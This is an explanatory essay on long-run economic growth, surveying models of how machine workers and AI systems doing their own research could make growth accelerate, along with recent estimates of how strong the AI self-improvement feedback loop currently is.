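The conventional forecast uses the recent past instead of the whole record. Output per person in the United States has grown an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Other countries have grown faster while catching up with the leaders, but Japan's growth slowed once it caught up. Roodman reports that even in the United Nations' high projection, population growth falls to 0.7% a year by 2100. Adding that to the 1.7% gives about 2.4%, which is how economists arrive at long-run world growth of 2.5% a year or less.

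Davidson reports a survey in which economists' mean forecast for growth in output per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year. Every respondent thought it 90% likely that average growth would stay below 5%. But the survey showed them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000, and they rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. Davidson would rely more on the recent trend for the near future and give the long-run acceleration more weight over longer periods.

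Population may grow more slowly than these forecasts assume. The United Nations now expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Rhein-Zeitung. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion by 2056 if current trends continue, and they think world fertility is probably already too low to keep the population stable (APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*).

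Davidson finds stagnation plausible because of slower growth in the number of researchers. That number has grown exponentially over the last 80 years, while output per person has grown at only a constant rate. He explains this by supposing that each 1% improvement in technology takes more research than the last.

The economist Charles Jones has studied what happens if the population shrinks. Each generation then adds fewer ideas than the one before, and the total stock of ideas approaches a limit. In a simple version, technology grows by 2% a year at first, and that rate falls in proportion to a research workforce that shrinks by 1% a year. Technology then never improves by more than a factor of e², or about 7.4. The same link between people and ideas that Kremer used to explain faster growth in the past would now slow growth down.

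Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, challenge even the assumption that productivity grows by a constant percentage. They compare an exponential model of total factor productivity, in which each year's gain is proportional to the level already reached, with an additive model, in which the gain is about the same absolute amount each year and the percentage rate therefore falls over time. If US productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since then. Growth was therefore about 2.5% a year at first and about 1.25% after 40 years, when productivity had doubled.

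They tested which model would have given better forecasts ten years ahead, using US data from 1890 to 2022 and updating their confidence in each model as new figures arrived. The evidence up to 1960 was inconclusive. By 2022, the probability of the additive model was close to 100%, even starting from a strong belief in the exponential one. The additive model also did better in most of the 23 countries they studied, where the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger. They found no lasting upward curve even in the Asian "miracle" economies.

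If US productivity keeps rising in steps of the same size, it will be growing by only about 0.7% a year in 2047, the year output becomes infinite in Roodman's median simulation. Total output would grow faster than productivity, because capital and the workforce can grow too. But a superexponential curve bends upwards more than an exponential one, so evidence against the exponential model of the last 90 years is stronger evidence against Roodman's curve over the same period.

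But the additive model does not rule out a future acceleration. The yearly step in US productivity roughly tripled between the 1930s and 1950, and neither model could have predicted it. Jones and colleagues note that steps have become larger during industrial revolutions. They claim only that a straight line is a useful approximation, and they accept that their data cannot exclude a slight upward curve. The long record could be a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, and we cannot use the test to predict when the next one will begin.

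Roodman argues that standard models produce steady growth largely because economists assume that technology and the workforce grow at steady rates set outside the model. Charles Jones has proposed population growth as the most plausible source of steady economic growth, but US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in output per person hardly changed. Recent growth has been very steady, but Roodman knows of no explanation for this as simple as the one for acceleration.

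Roodman also built a larger model in which technology, capital, population and skills all depend on output. In this model, the economy almost never grows at a steady rate and instead shrinks or accelerates. It can accelerate even if research gets harder as technology advances. In Roodman's calculations from US data for 1930 to 2015, a 1% rise in technology reduced the new technology gained from each unit of research spending by about 3%. In his example economy, the tendency to accelerate would disappear only if that reduction reached 9%.

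But this result requires every important input to grow when output does. Steady growth becomes possible again if some inputs do not grow with output, and the human workforce has largely stopped doing so. Based on the long record, growth could speed up again if something took over the role that population played before 1880, but we cannot predict from the record whether or when that will happen.

### What the infinity could mean

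Roodman treats the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model leaves out something that becomes important as growth speeds up, rather than as a forecast. He considers three candidates. The equation assumes that new ideas and investments take effect instantly, which may be a fair approximation when growth is 1% a year but not when it is 1% an hour. Correcting this would still leave output enormous, and he thinks AI is the most plausible way for output to grow that large. The model also fixes the rules for dividing output between consumption and investment, whereas people would change their behaviour in such a boom. Finally, it ignores the limits that energy and other natural resources place on production.

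He explored the last of these in a simulation. His larger model normally holds natural resources constant, and output still becomes infinite. In the new version, resources renew themselves by 0.1% a year, and production uses them up. While the economy is small, renewal exceeds use, so resources accumulate and the takeoff comes about 1,000 years earlier. As output shoots up, the economy consumes resources far faster than they renew, until the stock collapses and output falls to zero.

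Roodman chose the rates of resource renewal and use for illustration, so the simulation can't be used to estimate how likely a collapse is. He hopes it is unrealistic, partly because people would react as resources ran short. The simulated economy accelerates and then crashes, so critics can't reject every model of accelerating growth on the grounds that such models lead to infinity. Roodman concludes that the human system may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could break from its trend in either direction.

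## Why would machines that can do human work raise the growth rate?

Output, people and ideas used to increase one another. That loop has largely stopped, but machines could restart it. If machines could do the work that people do, higher output could again expand the workforce, because the world can build as many machines as it is willing to pay for.

### Why investment alone runs out

The standard model of production is a general version of the formula given earlier:

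Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

The letters mean the same as before, and the number a, usually about 0.3, determines how strongly output responds to capital.

Suppose an economy's capital is worth three times its annual output. It invests 25% of its output, and 5% of its capital wears out each year. Investment adds 8.3% to the capital stock, so after wear the stock grows by 3.3%. If technology and the workforce stay the same, output grows by only about 1%. Output therefore falls behind capital, and a growing share of investment goes to replacing worn-out capital. Growth stops once capital is worth five times output. By then capital has roughly doubled, and output has risen by about a quarter.

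Saving more has only a level effect, meaning that it raises output without permanently raising the growth rate. If the economy invested half of its output, output would rise by about two thirds and then stop rising. Davidson gives the example of handing out more and more laptops. At first people get more work done, but eventually nobody is left to use the next one.

In this model, lasting growth requires more workers or better technology. According to Trammell and Korinek, technology in the developed world has made labour about 2% more productive each year since the Industrial Revolution. They add that inventors have had good reason to focus on labour, because it is the scarcer input and limits output, so inventions that make it more productive earn the most.

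### What changes when machines can do the work

Now suppose that somebody invents a machine that can do everything a worker can. L then counts both people and machines, and investment can increase both K and L. An economy that doubles its equipment and its machine workers doubles its output. Once people are a tiny part of the workforce, output stays in proportion to the total stock of capital, including the machine workers, and there are no diminishing returns to investment. The growth rate is then:

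growth = s × (Y / K) − d

Here s is the share of output invested, d is the share of capital that wears out each year, and K includes the machine workers.

With the figures used above, the economy grows by 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or 3.3% a year. The world economy grows about that fast today, so replacing every worker would not necessarily speed up growth. But this economy could keep growing by 3.3% a year without any new technology, whereas the economy with a fixed workforce stopped growing. If machines instead produced twice their own value each year and 20% of them wore out, the economy would grow by 0.25 × 2 − 0.20, or 30% a year. Trammell and Korinek interpret Y / K as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, which is one third in the first case and two in the second.

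Output per unit of capital depends largely on the price of a machine worker. With a equal to 0.3, the most productive choice is to put 70% of capital into machine workers and 30% into the equipment they use. If the price of a machine worker halves, output per unit of capital rises by about 62%. Erdil and Besiroglu used this model to ask how cheap a machine worker would have to be for explosive growth. Using figures for the capital and workforce of the United States, they found that growth exceeds 30% a year if the price is no more than:

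$150,000 × s^(10/7)

The limit is about $15,000 if the economy invests 20% of its output, and about $5,600 if it invests 10%. Both figures depend on the assumptions that technology stays constant and that depreciation is far below 30%. The table extends the calculation to other prices, with 25% of output invested.

| Price of a machine worker | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth with 5% depreciation | Growth with 20% depreciation |
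|---|---|---|---|
| $130,000 | $0.33 | 3.3% | negative |
| $50,000 | $0.65 | 11% | negative |
| $15,000 | $1.50 | 33% | 18% |
| $10,000 | $2.00 | 45% | 30% |

A negative figure means machines wear out faster than their own output can replace them, so the economy would still depend on people. Electricity and repairs lower growth further because they use up output that could otherwise be invested.

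Erdil and Besiroglu's own rough estimate of the price is $15,000. They assumed that a dollar's worth of computer hardware performs about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a year. For the human brain, they used researcher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²² a year, and divided this yearly figure by the one for hardware. At that price, the economy would need to invest 20% of its output, which Western countries have often done and several East Asian countries have far exceeded.

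This estimate covers only a computer, not the robot body needed to replace a bricklayer. It also assumes software as efficient as the brain. The brain's computing power is very uncertain. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, which would put the computer's price between $150,000 and $15 million. At $150,000, with 5% depreciation, growth would be under 3%. On the other hand, Erdil and Besiroglu held hardware prices constant, although computing has been getting cheaper for decades.

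Machine workers could be profitable long before they were cheap enough for explosive growth. In a model by Trammell and Korinek, firms start to build machine workers once these earn as much per dollar invested as ordinary equipment. With the same American figures, that happens when a machine costs about $1 million, provided that it lasts as long as other equipment and costs little to run. This threshold rises with wages. If wages grew by 2% a year, a $4 million machine would become worth building after about 70 years, even if its price never fell. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines can do all work at some price, rising wages will eventually make them profitable. This assumes that wages keep growing until then, which is doubtful if the number of researchers stops growing.

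The economy must also save enough to pay for the machines. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines when income from machines and other capital provides enough saving to finance further automation. Automation could raise or lower saving. People who live mainly on income from capital tend to save more than wage earners, so a shift of income towards capital might raise saving. But workers who lose income to machines have less to save, and the economists Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff have shown that this can slow later investment.

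Trammell and Korinek argue that too little saving is unlikely to stop growth from speeding up if machines keep getting more productive. In the usual model, people save so that their consumption grows at a rate of (r − p) / η, where r is the return on investment, p measures impatience, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With a return of 50%, impatience of 2% and η equal to 2, consumption grows by about 24% a year. A rising return makes it grow faster, unless people lose interest in extra consumption quickly enough as they get richer.

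### Why the machines would have to plan

A machine that only carries out instructions still needs a person to give them. If one manager can direct ten machines, a thousand managers can direct ten thousand, and any additional machines would sit idle. Investment can increase the supply of managers along with the supply of machines only if machines can also do the manager's job.

Growiec (2025), in *Hardware, Software, and the Future*, builds this distinction into a model of production. All production combines physical action with a set of instructions. On a building site, the crane's motor lifts the load and its driver decides what to lift. Growiec calls the physical part hardware, which includes human muscles as well as machines, and the instructions software, which includes human thought as well as computer programs. He assumes that both are essential and that the elasticity of substitution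 between them is below 1.

If that elasticity is 0.5, and planning and physical work each earn half of all income at the start, an unlimited supply of one without more of the other could at most double output. Sustained growth from investment therefore needs machines for both.

Today's computers already do some mental work without removing this limit. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. According to *The Hardware-Software Framework*, programs and human thought have so far been complements because people still have to do some of the thinking tasks, but the two would become substitutes once programs could do all the essential ones.

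*Hardware and software* (2024) applies the same framework to the United States from 1968 to 2019. Programs supplied a rising share of software in this broad sense, and software as a whole grew faster than hardware. The paper forecasts full automation and growth about ten times faster. The historical figures show computers taking on more of the mental work, but the forecast of faster growth depends on the assumption that they will eventually do all of it.

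### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

The theory of growth modes described a historical pattern but did not explain what would cause the next acceleration. In 2001, Hanson worked out one possible cause in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. He extended a standard growth model to include ordinary computers, which help people work, and intelligent ones, which can replace them. In the model, firms build intelligent machines only once the machines cost less than the workers they replace.

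Hanson chose several assumptions to keep his estimates conservative. In his model, doubling every input raises output by only about 71%, so investment alone cannot sustain growth, and general technology improves by 1% a year regardless of what happens to the economy. He also ignored depreciation and assumed that firms could build and install machines instantly, both of which make growth faster. Based on past trends, he assumed that the price of computers halves every two years.

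In this model, growth settles at:

growth = (g + h × n + m × p) / (1 − k − m)

Here g is the growth of general technology, n is population growth (1.5%), and p is the rate at which computer prices fall (about 35% a year). h, m and k measure how strongly output responds to human labour, computers and other capital, respectively. When intelligent machines take over human work, the weight on human labour (h) moves to computers (m).

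The first three rows of the table follow Hanson's cases, and the last uses his formula with constant computer prices.

| Case | Weight on human labour (h) | Weight on computers (m) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before intelligent machines | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4.3% |
| Machines do all the work | 0 | 0.27 | 45% |
| Some jobs remain exclusively human | 0.05 | 0.22 | 31% |
| Machines do all the work, constant computer prices | 0 | 0.27 | 4.3% |

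With machines doing all the work, output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If some jobs remain exclusively human, perhaps because customers value being served by a person, output doubles every 27 months.

The last row shows that the result depends heavily on falling computer prices. If prices stayed constant after the change, growth would be no higher than it was before the change, when prices were falling. Cheaper computers directly affect only a small part of production before the change, but afterwards they affect all the work that people used to do. Hanson's model therefore predicts a large acceleration only if the price of machine workers falls about as fast as the price of computers has, and the price of robots made of motors and steel may not fall that fast.

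The result is also sensitive to returns to scale. When Hanson raised all the weights by 20%, the doubling time fell below six months. In another version, where technology improves with accumulated production experience, moving just one percentage point of weight from people to computers made growth speed up without limit. He kept to the simpler version so that readers would not attribute his results to an unusual model.

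Growth can also accelerate if machines take over jobs gradually. In a further version of the model, people have a larger advantage over computers in some jobs than in others, and computers take over more jobs as computer prices fall. Suppose jobs are ranked by the size of that advantage, and people are three times better, relative to computers, at a job three quarters of the way up the ranking than at one a quarter of the way up. Machines could then go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years, if output per person grew by 22% a year over that time. This speed again comes from computer prices halving every two years.

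Hanson argued that the model was plausible by citing a projection from his historical work, in which the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. That date was wrong, but the model itself does not include a date, because the change begins only when machines can replace workers at a low enough price.

### When growth follows computing power

In his model, Restrepo assumes that machines can do any economically valuable work given enough computing power, and that the world's computing power keeps growing without limit. He then asks which work the economy would automate.

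Restrepo distinguishes between bottleneck work and supplementary work. Output cannot keep growing unless bottleneck work grows too or becomes ever more valuable. He suggests producing food and energy as possible examples. Supplementary work, which might include live performance and hospitality, can stay at the same level while the rest of the economy grows.

He shows that machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work. Suppose they did everything except grow food. As computing power increased, the economy would produce more and more of everything else but the same amount of food. Extra food would become so valuable that it would be worth producing with computers and machinery, however much computing power that took. Some supplementary work may stay with people indefinitely because it never becomes valuable enough to justify the computing power.

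If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Once machines can do people's work, output equals A(Q + H), where Q is the world's computing power, H is the computing power machines would need to do the work people do, and A is the output from each unit of computing power. People and machines no longer limit each other, because each worker adds as much output as a certain amount of computing would. Suppose Q grows by 40% a year while H and A stay the same. Output grows by 20% a year when Q equals H, and by almost 40% when Q is a hundred times H. In the long run, output grows as fast as computing power, even if some supplementary work is not automated.

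Restrepo writes that the world's computing power rose from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year. Economic growth at that rate would be close to explosive. But total computing power is now about 10²¹ operations a second, which by his estimates for the brain equals that of only 1,000 to 100,000 people. Even if machines could do all work tomorrow, people would still provide nearly all of the combined human and machine computing power, so rapid growth in machine computing power would add little to output for years.

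Restrepo's model also takes the growth of computing power as given and, where the work is physical, counts energy along with computing power. In a real economy, somebody has to pay for the chips, power stations and robots out of current output, so the growth of computing power depends on saving, the price of machines and how fast they wear out, as in the two worked cases. His result implies that people need not hold growth back once machines can do all bottleneck work, but it does not determine how fast growth would be.

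### Why growth would keep accelerating

The two cases above held technology constant. If technology improves, each machine produces more, and the economy can build new machines faster. Suppose output per unit of capital rises by 2% a year, no faster than technology has raised the productivity of labour in the past. The table shows how fast the stock of capital would grow, starting from each case.

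| Years | Starting from 3.3% | Starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 30% |
| 10 | 5.2% | 41% |
| 35 | 12% | 80% |
| 70 | 28% | 180% |

Output grows about two percentage points faster than capital, because each machine also becomes more productive. Even the economy that began with expensive machines reaches explosive growth after about 70 years. Its growth rate keeps rising, although technology improves at a steady pace. In today's economy, the same 2% improvement produces steady growth, because it does not increase the number of workers.

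Inventors might also focus more on making machines productive. Once machines can replace workers, labour no longer limits output, so inventions that improve machines become more profitable than inventions that help workers. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

Natural resources could prevent this acceleration while still allowing much faster growth. In a review published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, Trammell and Korinek consider an economy that relies on machines and a fixed supply of land. They report that natural resources earn less than 5% of income. If the share is 5% and machines replace all workers, long-run growth is the growth rate of technology divided by 0.05. Technology that improves by 1% a year would produce growth of 20% a year, compared with about 1.5% before automation.

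The economy could take a very long time to reach that rate. If it began with machines as expensive as in the 3.3% case, output would grow by about 4% a year at first and by only about 11% after a century. So comparing long-run rates is little help in predicting growth over the first few decades, which depends much more on the price of the machines.

Davidson connects these models to the older loop, which he thinks broke around 1880. If machines took the place of the extra people, more ideas would lead to more output, more output to more machines, and more machines to more ideas. Capital, labour and technology would again all increase with output. Because the three together have increasing returns to scale, growth would speed up.

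Part of Davidson's evidence for the older loop is Kremer's comparison of five regions that had been isolated from one another. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC. If the two rankings were unrelated, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 120. But Davidson notes that Eurasia also began with better plants and animals for farming than Australia, which could explain part of the ranking without any effect of population on ideas.

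In Davidson's loop, unlike in Hanson's main model, technology improves faster as the number of machines increases. That would happen most directly if machines also did the research, but even if they did not, a richer economy could pay for more research by people. Many standard growth models give explosive growth once machines can replace workers, and Erdil and Besiroglu treat this as strong support for the idea. But these models all depend on investment being able to increase the workforce, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth at more than a third if machines become able to do any human job more cheaply than people.

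### If machines replace only some workers or tasks

In many models, investment can drive growth even if machines don't fully replace workers, as long as the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour rises above 1. Machines can then be worse than people at some work, if enough of them can make up the difference.

However, an elasticity above 1 does not guarantee fast growth. Suppose the elasticity is 2, capital earns a third of income, and annual output starts at a third of the capital stock. As machines accumulate, that ratio falls towards a ninth of its starting level, so annual output approaches about 4% of the capital stock. Investing a quarter of that output would not replace the capital lost to 5% annual depreciation. Machines would have to become nine times more productive before investment alone could sustain growth of 3.3%. Trammell and Korinek's prediction of a dramatic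 acceleration likewise does not apply to economies that save almost nothing or whose machines reproduce very slowly.

Replacement could also start in the industries that make machines. If robots could build robots but consumer goods still needed people, the number of robots could grow very quickly. If the stock of robots grew by 30% a year and consumer goods followed the standard formula with a equal to 0.3, consumption would grow by about 8% a year, much faster than today. Trammell and Korinek treat this as a special case because it needs an elasticity of exactly 1 in consumer industries. If the elasticity were lower, the shortage of workers would eventually limit consumption.

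More commonly, partial replacement means that machines do some tasks and people do the rest. In a model where output needs many equally important tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, automating a share b of the tasks can raise output to at most 1 / (1 − b)² times its level without automation, however plentiful machines are. The limit is four times when half the tasks are automated, 100 times at 90% and 10,000 times at 99%. As automation spreads, people move to the remaining tasks, so each of those gets more labour.

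Automating a fixed set of tasks therefore raises the level of output but boosts growth only temporarily. Steady growth requires continuing automation. In this example, automating 2% of the remaining tasks each year would add about 4 percentage points to annual growth. Past growth may have come partly from continuing automation, in which case AI would have to automate tasks faster than before to raise the growth rate.

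The temporary boost could still be very large, as *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* points out. If automation rose from half of all tasks to 90% over ten years, the limit on output would rise 25-fold, or about 38% a year. To keep up with that limit, the economy would have to build machines just as quickly, which would require them to be cheap. Otherwise the same increase would take much longer, and growth might never come close to 30%.

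Automation might also spread because capital accumulates. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), labour and capital complement each other at any given level of automation, as they do today. But more data and capital make it worthwhile to automate more tasks, until machines do almost everything. If productivity also rises with output, growth becomes explosive. In this model, investment can eventually replace labour even though the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is low today. But this result depends on machines becoming able to do the remaining tasks as they gain data, and we cannot infer from the current elasticity whether they will.

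Partial automation could add little to growth over the next few years. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model AI that automates a growing share of mental work between 2026 and 2030. In the most modest of their three scenarios, this automation adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030.

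## What happens if machines also do the research?

In most of the models above, technology improves at a preset pace. If machines also did the research, better technology would enlarge the research workforce, which would then improve technology further. This loop could speed up or die away, depending mainly on how quickly research gets harder.

### An equation for new ideas

Charles Jones proposed the standard equation for research in 1995. Written for the growth rate of technology, it is:

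growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

A is the level of technology, R is research effort (for now, the number of researchers), and c is a constant. The number λ is at most 1, because people working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes technology grow only 68% faster. The number β measures how much harder research becomes as technology advances. If β is 1, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate once technology has doubled. Kremer's account of early history is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0, so growth depends only on the number of people.

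When β is above 0, a fixed number of researchers keeps improving technology, but by a smaller percentage each year. Steady growth requires research effort to keep growing, and technology then grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. Economists call λ/β the return to research, which is the number of times technology doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb looked for this pattern and found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite their work as evidence that traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors need ever more research to keep growing steadily.

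Research can still be worth the effort when ideas get harder to find. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold over four decades, a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with nearly five doublings of density.

### When the researchers are machines

Unlike human researchers, an AI system can run in as many copies as a company's computers allow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which better AI enlarges the effective research workforce and that workforce builds better AI. Similar loops already exist in chip design, where engineers use better chips to run better design tools.

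We can put the loop into Jones's equation, as Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, does. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a unit of computing power can do, and let C be the amount of computing power. If machines do all the research, then R = C × A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = c × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With computing power fixed, this is the curve that von Foerster fitted to world population, with λ − β as the scale effect. Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, that is, if the return to research is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes one year.

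| | λ − β = 0.5 | λ − β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.71 times | 1.41 times |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 1.4 years |
| Fifth doubling | 3 months | 4 years |
| Tenth doubling | 16 days | 23 years |
| Time for all ten | 3.3 years | 75 years |

In the first case, any number of doublings fits into about 3.4 years. In the second, progress slows down even though machines do all the research, but efficiency eventually rises a thousandfold. Fully automating research is therefore not enough to make progress accelerate. It could still bring an initial burst of progress, because replacing a few thousand people with millions of machines immediately raises research effort.

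The first case cannot continue for long, because its twentieth doubling would take about 12 hours and developers need time to train and test each new system. Ord calls the time taken by one trip around the loop the generation time. He shows that progress can reach infinity at a definite date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If it has a minimum, such as a month, progress can still be faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Ord also notes that this kind of model describes an explosion in the amount of machine labour. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because the machines might become more intelligent as well as more efficient.

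*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) adapts the reproduction number from the study of epidemics to compare how much each gain in AI boosts later research with how much harder research has become. When this number is above 1, a small gain leads to larger gains in later generations. If it is 1.5 and a generation takes six months, the extra progress can grow by a factor of at most 2.25 a year, however much money and computing power go into research.

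The reproduction number can fall back below 1 as research gets harder, so acceleration may be temporary. It can also be above 1 for an industry even when it is below 1 for every company in it. For example, if each of two companies has a number of 0.7 on its own and gains another 0.4 from the other's advances, their combined number is 1.1.

### If machines do only part of the research

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model the same loop between ideas, output and machines that Davidson describes, with machines doing some of the research and some of the production. If machines do all the research, output becomes infinite at a definite date, provided that existing ideas still make new ones easier to find. If machines do only part of it, the condition for such an explosion is:

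(e × b) / ((1 − a) × β) > 1

Here, a is the share of production tasks that machines do, b is their share of research tasks, and e is the percentage by which output rises when technology improves by 1%. If e is 1 and machines do the same share of both kinds of task, that share must exceed one third when β is 0.5 and three quarters when β is 3. The printed chapter's proof contains an error, but Charles Jones has since added a note crediting Trammell with a correct proof.

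This condition holds only if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. If it is lower, the tasks left to people limit research just as they limit production, and automating a fixed share of research raises growth only temporarily. Aghion and colleagues also consider a case in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year. With an elasticity of 0.5, as in the production example, automating 2% of the remaining tasks a year has the same long-run effect as 4% annual growth in the number of researchers. If β is 2, that permanently adds two percentage points to the growth rate of technology, but growth does not keep accelerating.

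Progress can keep accelerating if automation itself speeds up as AI improves. Karthik Tadepalli models this case in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and finds that capability and efficiency must both improve fast enough, because neither can make up for the other. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does per unit of computing power. With his elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, machines that can do half of all research tasks could multiply research effort by at most six, however many machines there were. If a company's computers could supply only as much labour as its existing staff, machines that could do every task would at most double its research.

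Machines might also change how quickly research gets harder. Aghion and colleagues give two reasons why it does. The first is that people have to learn more and more before they reach the frontier of a field. AI might avoid this problem because it can absorb far more knowledge than one person. The second is that researchers find the easiest ideas first. Aghion and colleagues compare this to fishing in a pond, where better fishermen do not add more fish, so this problem would hold back machines too.

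### The loop through computing power

The calculation so far has held computing power fixed, but better AI earns money that can buy more computing power. Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 1, so that software progress slows down if computing power is fixed. If every 1% gain in efficiency also leads companies to add 0.5% more computing power, research effort grows by 1.5% for each 1% gain. The exponent in the equation becomes 0.8 × 1.5 − 1, or 0.2, which is positive, so progress speeds up.

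*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a general model of these feedback loops. Advances in one research sector, such as software or hardware, make research in the others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is strong enough alone.

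In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, with full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors, output becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. The result depends on both automation assumptions, and full automation of software research goes well beyond what AI companies have reported.

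Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough probabilities that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself once AI research is automated. They are about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These are the authors' judgements, supported only by qualitative reasons. The loops with higher probabilities are also slower, since building a chip factory takes much longer than writing a program.

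### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the software loop with existing data. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates from the results of many tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7.

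Their calculation follows the loop around once:

1. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model of given ability. Doubling it has the same effect as training with twice the computing power, which on past data raises the index by about 4.5 points.
2. More capable AI raises research productivity by some percentage per point. This is the unknown quantity.
3. The return to research is about 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. Doubling research effort therefore doubles efficiency.

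The loop sustains itself only if a gain of 4.5 points roughly doubles research effort, which requires each point to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

They estimate that each point actually raises productivity by about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent, a program that writes and runs code by itself. There was no conclusive evidence then that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% a point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, so each round of progress is weaker than the last. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

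Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and the 9% is probably too high for the period it covers. Staff judged their own productivity, and people tend to overestimate such gains. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would be 2% to 4% a point. Faster engineers also don't speed up the other inputs to research. AI companies spend heavily on computing power for experiments, and by one estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has a weight of a third, a fourfold gain in its productivity raises total research effort by only about 3% a point.

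However, the calculation averages over 16 points, and the gain per point has probably been rising. Small improvements to chatbots helped researchers little when AI could barely write code, but now a slightly better coding agent can save them a lot of time. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold improvement per year but also list estimates from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), cites estimates of threefold to sixfold. The next table repeats the calculation for each rate and leaves the other figures unchanged.

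| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Gain per index point needed for self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 6-fold | 9% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

The 9% figure is already about at the threshold if the sixfold estimate is right, but far below it if the lowest estimate is right. The growth of research effort is also uncertain, because companies publish almost nothing about how much computing power they use to run AI researchers.

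Another weakness is the assumption that better algorithms can replace computing power. Research by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that many recent advances help large models much more than small ones. If so, these advances may help only as companies build larger computers, and progress could stall if computing power stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues offer the partial reply that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models because computing power was growing, and might find other methods if that growth stopped.

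METR has also tested whether spending more on AI agents to do research keeps producing results. Its agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. They found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to human labour held up much better, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' result comes from a single run on one problem, but it is consistent with today's agents finding the easy improvements and then getting stuck.

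Tadepalli's estimates, published in October 2026, are somewhat more favourable to acceleration. He measures capability by the length of tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled every four to seven months. For efficiency, he uses published estimates of algorithmic progress. He estimates a rate of return of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both need to be above 1 for acceleration.

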